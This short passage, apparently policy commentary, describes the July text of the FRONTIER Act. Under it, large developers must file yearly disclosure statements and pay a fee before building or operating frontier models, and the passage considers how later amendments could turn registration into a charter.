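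Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not build or operate a frontier model unless it files a yearly disclosure statement and pays a fee. The penalty for ignoring this rule is only $10,000 a day, and officials have no power to reject a complete and accurate statement. Congress could later let them refuse or cancel a registration on stated safety grounds, after a hearing, which would in effect make the registration a charter.
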